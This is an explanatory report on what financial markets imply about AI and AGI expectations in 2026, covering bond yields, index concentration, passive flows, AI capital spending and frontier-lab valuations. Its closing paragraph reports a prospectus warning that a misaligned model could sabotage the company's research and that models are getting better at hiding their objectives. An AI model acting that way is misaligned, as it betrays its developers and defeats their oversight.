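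Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think the falls in yields could be good news. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default around the releases, which gives this explanation little support. The gain to the government would also be smaller if AI moved income from wages to profits, which America generally taxes more lightly. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) raises a problem for both explanations. It adds models that anyone can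 download and modify, for a total of 47, and finds that yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, although the rise was harder to distinguish from chance. The technology is much the same in both, so a general belief about AI and growth can't easily explain the difference. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will get the gains, which closed models may concentrate in a few companies and open ones may spread around.

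## How much do index weights and passive money distort the picture?

Many people own AI shares they never chose, because they hold index funds. These funds usually hold each company in proportion to its market value, so AI companies make up more of a fund when their share prices rise faster than others'. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) puts the ten largest companies at almost 40% of the S&P 500 in early September 2026, up from 17% in 2015.

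Index funds didn't need to buy extra shares for this to happen. If a fund has $5 of every $100 in one company, and that company's share price triples while all other prices stay the same, the fund will have $15 of every $110 in that company, or 13.6%, without its managers choosing to invest more.

### How much of the indexes is AI?

The ten largest companies are a poor measure of AI exposure because they can include a drugmaker such as Eli Lilly. The table covers a narrower group: the four hyperscalers and the two largest AI chip designers, Nvidia and Broadcom. It gives their weights in an S&P 500 tracker fund and in the MSCI World index, which covers 23 rich countries. The fund weights come from AJ Bell's *iShares Core S&P 500 UCITS ETF USD (Dist) (IUSA)* (2026), and the index weights come from an MSCI factsheet (2026).

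| Company | S&P 500 fund, 13 August 2026 | MSCI World, 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.12% | 5.25% |
| Microsoft | 5.50% | 4.11% |
| Alphabet (both kinds of share) | 5.44% | 3.28% |
| Amazon | 3.86% | 2.60% |
| Broadcom | 2.95% | 1.64% |
| Meta | 1.95% | 1.51% |
| All six | 27.82% | 18.39% |

The ten largest holdings made up 37.5% of the S&P 500 fund and 26.6% of MSCI World. Both lists count Alphabet twice, so the ten largest companies made up slightly more. American companies were 72.8% of MSCI World, so the six companies were about 25% of its American portion at the end of October. This suggests their share of the American market had fallen slightly since August, though the two indexes differ somewhat.

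High concentration alone isn't evidence that investors expect something unprecedented. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*, the ten largest companies last made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 in the mid-1960s. Carlson adds that other countries' stock markets are more concentrated than America's.

### How much money follows an index?

Index funds held 53.7% of the money in long-term American funds in June 2026, and 63.8% in funds that buy mainly American shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). Their share of long-term American funds was 19% in 2010. Kerzérho's *The Passive vs. Active Fund Monitor* (2026) found that passive funds also gained market share worldwide in 2025.

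These percentages make index funds sound more dominant than they are, because most American shares aren't in funds of this kind. The Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* estimates that at the end of 2025, index funds for American shares held 19% of the American stock market and actively managed ones held 11%. Other investors, including pension funds, hedge funds and individuals, held 69%.

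But some of those other investors copy an index without using a fund. In *The Passive Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, Chinco and Sammon (2024) used trading volume on the days when companies joined or left an index to work out how much money was following the indexes. They estimated that passive investors owned 33.5% of the American stock market in 2021, about twice the share held by index funds.

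People have good reasons unrelated to AI for choosing index funds. According to Morningstar, only a quarter of active funds survived and beat comparable passive funds over the ten years to June 2026. Someone who buys an S&P 500 fund for that reason puts about 28% of their investment into the six AI companies, even if they have no view on AGI.

### Reading an active manager's position

Active managers do choose, but they start from the benchmark. The useful measure of what they chose is the active weight:

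active weight = portfolio weight − benchmark weight

Suppose that technology is 35% of the index and 33% of a fund. A third of the fund is in technology, which looks like enthusiasm, but its active weight is −2 percentage points and the manager is betting against the sector. The effect on the fund's performance against its benchmark is

active weight × (return on technology − return on everything else)

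If technology returns 10 points more than other shares, the fund trails its benchmark by 0.2 points. The manager beats the benchmark only if technology does worse than the rest of the market. The net overweight readings in Bank of America's survey already make this correction.

Whether a fund is overweight in the six AI companies depends on the benchmark. A fund with 22% of its money in them would be about four points overweight against MSCI World, but three points underweight against the American part of the same index.

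A fund's technology weight also depends on what counts as technology. MSCI classifies Amazon and Tesla as consumer companies, and Alphabet and Meta as communications companies. The four made up 8.7% of MSCI World in October, on top of the 29.8% in the official technology sector. A manager could be underweight technology but hold enough Amazon and Alphabet to be overweight AI, so company weights are more informative than sector weights.

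Investors can't all be overweight AI at once. Index funds hold each company at roughly its market weight, so all other investors combined must too. If professional managers hold more than the market weight, other investors, perhaps households or foreign governments, must hold less. Surveys of managers therefore can't be taken as the view of investors in general.

### Can money move prices without any change of belief?

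Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, two financial economists, estimate in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) that each $1 moved from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. In the traditional view, buying that reflects no new information should barely affect the market, because better-informed investors would sell until prices fell back. Gabaix and Koijen's "inelastic markets hypothesis" holds that few large investors are free to sell in this way, so flows of money have big effects.

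A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that funds own all the shares in a market, worth $80 billion, along with $20 billion of bonds, and their rules require them to keep 80% in shares. Savers then move another $1.25 billion of bonds into the funds, which want to spend $1 billion of it on shares. But the funds already own every share, so they can only bid against one another. They end up with $21.25 billion of bonds and the same shares as before. The bidding stops when shares are again 80% of the total, which requires them to be worth

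4 × $21.25 billion = $85 billion

An attempt to buy $1 billion of shares has raised their value by $5 billion, although nobody has changed their forecast of any company's profits.

Real investors are less rigid, so Gabaix and Koijen used quarterly American data on what large groups of investors, such as pension funds, insurers and households, bought and sold. They found times when one group bought unusually heavily for reasons that others didn't seem to share, and measured how far the whole market moved.

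*Predictable Price Pressure*, by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon, adds support with evidence from dividends. Companies announce dividends weeks before they pay them, so the payment itself brings no news, but many shareholders use the cash to buy more shares. Hartzmark and Solomon found that the market rose more on days with large payments. Their estimates imply that each $1 of buying adds $1.50 to $2.30 to the market's value, well below $5 but far above zero.

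Critics rightly point out that the hypothesis is hard to test, mainly because it is hard to find purchases that are unrelated to news. If pension funds buy because they have noticed that the economy is improving, prices might have risen anyway. Gabaix and Koijen's method removes influences that all the groups share, but what remains may still reflect information. The estimates also have a wide margin of error because they rely on only a few decades of quarterly data.

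Companies can also weaken the effect by selling new shares when prices are high, as AI companies did in 2026. If flows push prices too high, patient investors also have a reason to sell. Gabaix and Koijen reply that hedge funds are small compared with the market, and that clients often withdraw their money just when the funds would need it to trade. This reply explains why prices might correct slowly better than why they would stay wrong for many years.

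Recent flows look too small to explain much of the AI boom, even if the $5 estimate is right. In June 2026, savers put $65.3 billion into index funds for American shares and withdrew $24.4 billion from active ones, a net flow of about $41 billion. On the $5 estimate, that would have raised the market's value by about $205 billion. If index funds still owned 19% of the market, it was worth about $80 trillion, so the rise would have been around a quarter of one per cent. May's net flow was only $6 billion. Some savers also sell shares they own directly to buy funds, which adds nothing to total demand.

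Money flowing into index funds could still favour the largest companies, even though a simple index fund buys the same fraction of every company. Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng argue in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* that these flows raise the largest companies' share prices most, especially if those companies are already overvalued. Investors who bet against such a company face bigger losses as its price climbs, so they become less willing to keep betting against it. This would raise the prices of Nvidia and Microsoft relative to smaller companies with no change in what anyone expects from AI.

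The hypothesis also implies that a rise in the market, or in one company's share price, doesn't show that most investors have become more optimistic. If $1 of buying adds $5 of market value, a minority of investors who came to expect AGI could add $2 trillion to the market's value by buying $400 billion of shares. The effect should be smaller for one company, because investors can replace one company's shares with another's more easily than they can replace shares altogether.

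### Trades that rules force

Some rules cap how much a fund may put in one company. In the European Union, an ordinary fund sold to the public can generally hold no more than 10% of its assets in a single company, though an index tracker can hold up to 20%. If a company makes up 12% of the benchmark, an active manager under the 10% limit must have an active weight of −2 points or lower, even if they think highly of the company.

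American rules have a similar effect. A fund that calls itself diversified generally can't add to its large holdings, meaning those above 5% of its assets, if together they would exceed a quarter of the fund. In August, four companies in the S&P 500 fund were above 5%:

8.12% + 6.67% + 5.50% + 5.44% = 25.73%

These were Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet. A diversified active fund therefore couldn't have bought all four up to their index weights. It wouldn't have had to sell if rising prices had pushed it over the limit, and a fund can ask its shareholders for permission to drop the "diversified" label.

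Capped index funds sometimes have to make very large trades. In June 2024, Nvidia overtook Apple in the index behind a large American technology fund run by State Street. The index's rules allowed only two of the largest companies to stay close to their full weight, so Nvidia's weight jumped from about 6% to about 21% and Apple's fell from about 22% to under 5%. The fund had to buy billions of dollars of Nvidia stock and sell billions of dollars of Apple stock because of a small change in their ranking.

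Funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of big non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, now have to buy large newly listed AI companies much sooner. Nasdaq cut the usual wait for large companies to join the index from at least three months to 15 trading days, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). The rule took effect on 1 May 2026. According to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*, a company qualifies if its total market value would place it among the top 40 members, and no other company has to leave.

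Anthropic began trading on 19 November and will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). More than $800 billion tracks the index, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds will have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares.

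That is under 0.4% of the company's $1.58 trillion value on 3 December, but most of its shares aren't for sale yet. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gives two estimates that include other indexes. The bank Berenberg thought index funds could buy more than $19 billion of its stock in the first month, and the research firm Intropic put such purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the listing. Index funds may have to buy more when early investors and employees become free to sell, because indexes then count more of the company's shares.

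Anthropic can't join the S&P 500 before late November 2027, so funds that track the index won't buy it yet. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided not to relax its entry rules for giant companies, which must still trade for at least 12 months and show a profit over both the latest quarter and the latest four quarters combined. S&P did make entry easier for its indexes of the whole American market. Two savers who both want "the market" may own different amounts of Anthropic because two committees made different choices.

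Index rules also change what an active manager's position means. A manager judged against the S&P 500 who puts 1% of a fund in Anthropic has an active weight of one percentage point, because the index doesn't include the company. From 21 December, a manager judged against the Nasdaq-100 who owns no Anthropic shares will be underweight, even if they just haven't studied the company yet.

### What still counts as evidence

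Active weights in individual companies are still useful if the manager was free to choose them. The best-known source for American funds is the 13F filing, a quarterly disclosure of a large manager's listed US shares and options. It leaves out most foreign shares, private stakes and bets on falling prices, so a fund that seems heavily overweight Nvidia may have offset that position with one the filing doesn't show.

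Index weights are less able to explain why a fund holds options, because few benchmarks contain them. A manager who buys the right to purchase a chipmaker's shares at double today's price until 2028 loses the whole payment if the shares are still below that price when the option expires. But the filings list options at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the fund paid. A fund that buys the right to sell shares may also be insuring a holding it wants to keep, rather than betting that the price will fall.

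Even hedge funds, which are freer to choose, held a much smaller share in the Magnificent Seven than an index saver did. Goldman Sachs's record figure for early October put the seven companies at 22% of hedge funds' exposure to American shares, while six of them already made up over 31% of the S&P 500 fund in August. The rise from 14% in June does show that hedge funds were choosing to concentrate on these companies, because it is far larger than any change in the companies' index weight over those months. However, the funds may have wanted safety in large, profitable businesses rather than a bet on AI.

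Price changes around news also remain fairly good evidence of what investors believe, even after allowing for passive money. An index fund doesn't trade because a lab has released a better model, so the first price movements come mostly from people who decided to act. This reasoning holds only if no forced trade is due soon. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 50% over the six trading days up to 3 December, but its likely index entry date had been public since mid-November. Some buyers may have become more confident in the company's technology, while others may have planned to sell to the index funds on 21 December.

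## Why do some investors doubt that AI spending will pay?

Many investors doubt that technology companies will earn back the money they are spending on AI, and that doubt contributed to a sharp fall in AI shares in October 2026. Some think AI won't become capable enough to be worth its cost, which amounts to disbelief in AGI. Others expect very capable AI but think that customers will get the gains because of competition, or that the profits will come too late for today's shareholders.

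### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows how their spending plans for the whole year have grown.

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
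|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $210.2 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's expected total at $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.2 trillion for cloud companies worldwide, according to a headline in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026).

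These companies used to pay for their data centres easily out of their own cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its cash from operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

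### How much revenue would pay for it?

The calculation below assumes that $600 billion of the 2026 spending goes on AI and the rest on things like Amazon's robots and satellites. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years. The other 35% goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. The calculation applies that split to the whole $600 billion and assumes that the buildings last 20 years.

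Investors want their money back and a return on top, say 10% a year. The standard formula for a mortgage gives the equal yearly payment that provides both:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the return and n is the life of the asset in years. Part of the payment covers depreciation, which is the cost of the asset spread evenly over its life. The rest is the return on money that the owner has not yet recovered. Data centres also need electricity, staff and repairs. If those running costs take 40% of revenue, 60% is left for the yearly payment.

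| In billions of dollars | Equipment | Buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 390 | 210 | 600 |
| Life | 6 years | 20 years | |
| Depreciation per year | 65.0 | 10.5 | 75.5 |
| Return per year, on average | 24.5 | 14.2 | 38.7 |
| Yearly payment | 89.5 | 24.7 | 114.2 |
| Revenue needed per year (payment ÷ 0.6) | 149 | 41 | 190 |

So one year's spending must bring in about $190 billion a year until the equipment wears out. The companies spend every year, so the amount they need grows. After six years of spending $600 billion a year, they would need to bring in about $1.1 trillion a year.

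OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models), take in much less than that. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together that is about $131 billion a year, and the labs can't pay all of it to data-centre owners because they have other costs.

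The cloud companies' sales give a more hopeful comparison. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33 billion, and Google Cloud more than doubled to $31 billion. Together, their annualised sales are over $155 billion higher than a year earlier. That isn't far short of $190 billion, and it came mostly from data centres built when the companies were spending less. But some of this growth is unrelated to AI, and much of it is the labs' money counted a second time. If total spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and AI's share of it stays the same, that year's data centres will need another $260 billion a year.

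### Will AI be capable enough?

Jim Covello, then Goldman Sachs's head of stock research, made the best-known case against AI's usefulness in the bank's *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?* in June 2024. Companies were expected to spend about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure over the following years. Covello argued that AI could justify that cost only by solving very complex problems, and that it wasn't designed to do so. He said the early internet had let firms sell things more cheaply, whereas AI was an expensive way to replace low-paid work. He also said nobody had found a transformative use for AI in the 18 months since ChatGPT came out.

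Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, disagreed in the same publication. He expected the cost of AI to fall and thought AI would eventually automate about a quarter of all work tasks. So far, events have favoured Briggs. AI can now complete software tasks that take people hours, and customers have paid for the improvement. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year in the first eight months of 2026.

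Revenue figures for private companies can be unreliable. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier reports that had put OpenAI's revenue far too high. OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. A sceptic could take this as a sign that customers have found the limits of what AI can do for them. But Anthropic's revenue rose from a reported $65 billion a year at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, so customers may instead have preferred a rival's product.

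### Will customers get the gains?

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, was sceptical about AI investment in 2024 for a different reason. In *AI's $600B Question*, he started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled that figure because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, and doubled it again so that the companies selling AI services could earn a 50% gross margin:

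$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

OpenAI's revenue at the time was about $3.4 billion a year. Even with generous guesses about what other companies would earn from AI, Cahn found a gap of $500 billion.

Cahn still thought that AI would create a lot of value, but he doubted that the owners of data centres would keep it, because any company with enough money could build its own and rent out the same chips. Airlines have the same problem, because once they have bought a plane, they would rather sell a cheap seat than leave it empty. Competition therefore drives fares down, and passengers get most of the benefit. An investor can hold this view and still expect AGI. By January 2026, two of Cahn's colleagues at Sequoia were announcing that AGI had arrived.

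One reply to Cahn is that the $600 billion can be spread over several years, because in a 2023 version of the argument he described the total as revenue over the whole life of the chips. Over five years, it comes to $120 billion a year, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic now take in together. However, the total has grown as companies have kept buying chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, and at that pace Cahn's formula gives about $820 billion.

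Some evidence suggests that competition will be fierce. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two to three years, with most large companies using several of them, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Meta expects to make its Muse model over ten times cheaper to run within a year. If its rivals do the same and prices fall tenfold, customers will have to use ten times as much AI for revenue to stay the same. Usage may already be growing faster than spending at Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out many companies' models. The amount of text it processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending on it by America's 500 largest companies rose nearly sevenfold, though the two figures cover different groups of customers.

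Profit margins don't yet show the damage Cahn predicted. Google Cloud's margin widened to 36.2% in the third quarter. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said prices for using high-quality models were higher than expected, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). But Hood also said demand still exceeded supply. Sellers can charge high prices during almost any shortage, and Cahn's argument is about what happens when the shortage ends.

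A company's AI can also compete with its older products. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that investors feared AI was taking business from search. If so, some of Alphabet's AI revenue replaces search revenue it would have earned anyway.

### Will the money come too late?

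Two estimates from late 2025 suggested that AI revenue would grow quickly but might not grow quickly enough. In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consulting firm Bain calculated that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short. Bain expected companies to spend $500 billion a year on data centres and assumed that a cloud company can afford to invest about a quarter of its revenue.

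The four hyperscalers are already well past both numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, their capital spending was 43% of their total revenue of about $486 billion, which includes Amazon's online shop and Meta's advertising. They could afford this for a while because their older businesses are very profitable and lenders trust them, but they can't do it indefinitely unless revenue catches up.

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that the industry would need much less, about $650 billion a year indefinitely, to earn 10% on its AI investments through 2030. They compared this to charging every iPhone user about $35 a month, though most of the money would come from employers. They also put it at about 0.6% of world output, which is small compared with what employers pay in wages. The two labs' current revenue would have to grow fivefold to reach $650 billion. It more than quadrupled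 in 2025, though from a much lower base.

Delay is especially costly for AI because the equipment doesn't last long, whereas a railway can still use its track if the passengers come ten years late. If the $390 billion of equipment in the earlier calculation earned nothing for two years, it would have only four years left to pay for itself and would need to bring in about $248 billion a year instead of $149 billion. An investor could therefore correctly predict that AGI will arrive in 2032 and still lose money on chips that a company bought in 2026.

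### How long do the chips last?

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks six years is far too long a period over which to spread the cost of AI chips. In November 2025, he argued that the chips stay useful for only two to three years because Nvidia releases better ones so often. He estimated that by using a longer period, the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits.

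If a company spends $390 billion on equipment and spreads the cost over six years, it records $65 billion a year. Over three years, it records $130 billion a year. The company has spent the same cash either way, but it must buy replacements sooner if the equipment lasts only three years. In that case, the revenue needed to pay for one year's spending rises from $190 billion to about $300 billion.

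Nvidia replied that its customers assume its chips last four to six years because they do, and that chips it sold in 2020 were still in active use. An old chip may be too slow to train the newest model but good enough to answer simple questions. Nvidia's customers disagree about the right figure. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

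The dispute remains unsettled, partly because computing power is so scarce. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones, so Burry's claim can't be properly tested until they have a choice. Microsoft has the most at stake, since about three-quarters of its latest quarterly spending went on short-lived assets.

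### Can the labs pay their bills?

The strongest sceptical argument of late 2026 is that much of this spending depends on two young companies. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue. Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computers, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing that discloses these commitments also lists a possible sharp slowdown in Anthropic's growth as a risk.

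Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by pointing to their order books. Amazon has $578 billion of unfilled cloud orders, and Microsoft has $677 billion of unfilled commercial orders. But an AI lab that missed its revenue targets for a year or two might be unable to honour its contracts, leaving the cloud company with data centres it had built for that lab.

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence against this argument. Its revenue rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, and at that pace it would pass $108 billion a year before May 2027. It would need to grow well beyond that to cover staff and other costs as well. The argument against AI spending is convincing about the risk to shareholders, but it doesn't depend on AI falling short of AGI. A lab could build AGI and still go bankrupt if a rival built it first or sold it more cheaply.

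### Do the companies expect AGI, or fear their rivals?

People who expect AGI soon sometimes cite AI spending as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats capital investment as a useful signal because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Spending hundreds of billions of dollars is better evidence of belief than a speech, but it is hard to tell what the companies are betting on.

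Some executives talk about very powerful AI. Meta (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone" in its third-quarter results. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, though Zuckerberg was also advertising a product. Fitzgerald counted uses of the word when the hyperscalers discussed their results, and found none by Amazon or Alphabet. Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" but justified the spending with a sales forecast. He thinks Amazon's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion of revenue a year within five to ten years. Amazon could achieve that without AGI.

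Fear of rivals could also explain a lot of the spending. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly.

Suppose that a company is worth $4 trillion and would lose half of that to its rivals if AI took off and it hadn't invested. It can protect itself by spending $200 billion on data centres. Even if it never gets any of that money back, the spending is worthwhile when

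chance that AI takes off × $2 trillion > $200 billion

which means any chance above 10%. AI wouldn't have to reach AGI to do this damage, only to become good enough to lure away search or cloud customers. A board that thinks AGI is unlikely could therefore approve the plan.

Fear explains less of the spending as spending rises, however. If the company had to spend $200 billion a year for five years to get the same protection, the chance would have to be above 50%. Companies that plan to spend even more in 2027 must either be fairly confident that AI will be very valuable or expect to recover much of their money. They can reasonably expect to recover much of it because they already have so many orders. Some of those orders come from labs that expect AGI, so a hyperscaler's spending may partly reflect its customers' belief in AGI rather than its own.

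### Why AI shares fell in July and October 2026

On 22 July, Alphabet beat forecasts for both revenue and profit, but it also raised its capital spending plan and admitted that short-term profits would come under pressure. Its shares fell by over 3% after hours because investors worried about how long the spending would take to pay off, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026).

October's falls were much broader. In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% and the S&P 500 lost 1.9% as investors worried about how much companies were borrowing to build data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. On 22 October, after Meta raised the bottom of its spending range, an index of chipmakers fell 6.7% and the Nasdaq fell 2.6%. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as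 Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) attributes the falls to doubts about the payoff from AI. By 30 October the Nasdaq-100 was 10% below its high for the month, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Logs October Slide as Chip and AI Stocks Weaken* (2026). Investors call a fall of that size a correction. The Nasdaq Composite ended October down by more than 5%.

Investors reacted very differently to the hyperscalers' results in the last week of October. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after hours and Amazon's by 7%, although both companies' cloud businesses were growing faster than before, while Microsoft's shares rose. Microsoft had spent less than analysts expected, and Hood said it would keep generating more cash than it spent through the financial year to June 2027. Alphabet and Amazon were both spending more cash than they brought in. This suggests investors cared a lot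 about cash, but Alphabet's search business had also slowed and Amazon had given a weak forecast for the Christmas season. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, wrote that Alphabet's problem was "how do we pay for it" rather than "nobody wants it".

Chipmakers' shareholders had the opposite worry. John reported that technology shares tumbled partly because investors thought companies might cut their spending on data centres after November's American elections. Nvidia earns revenue from hyperscalers' spending, so investors who come to doubt that the spending will pay may sell Alphabet for spending too much and Nvidia because Alphabet may soon spend less. They could do both without changing their minds about when AGI will arrive.

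## What do the valuations of frontier labs imply about AGI?

Hyperscalers have other businesses, so their share prices are weak evidence of whether investors expect AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI, and by December 2026 investors valued each at more than $1 trillion. Both labs also have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so these valuations are not clear evidence of a bet on AGI, even though they look like one. Anthropic's share price is compatible with either a one-in-three chance of AGI within five years or no chance at all.

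### What investors have paid

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public bought $93.5 billion of shares and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion at the same price. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), then recovered quickly. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first 20 minutes of trading (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

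The day before, 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave Anthropic's share price as $118.86 and its total value as $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. At that share count, the offer price valued the company at $1.1 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that this disappointed some, since people had once expected $2 trillion.

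Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). But quarterly growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became a third-quarter loss of $567 million, largely because Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Of the nine-month net loss of $104 billion, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and had to record a loss on them as its shares became more valuable.

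OpenAI is still private, and in March 2026 investors committed $122 billion to it, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Its next round has gone badly. In September it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, excluding the new money (The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026)). By December it had cut that to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, had secured about $11 billion, and had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which a financial adviser said that not one wealthy client was interested.

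At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be valued at 25 times its annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Anthropic's valuation on 3 December was about 19 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion. The $1.25 trillion is mostly an asking price that few investors have agreed to pay, so OpenAI's higher multiple doesn't show that investors think it is more likely to build AGI. OpenAI's revenue has also been flat, and its operating losses are nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

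### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares) cover risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warns that its models write much of its code and do more and more of its research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) could sabotage that work. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

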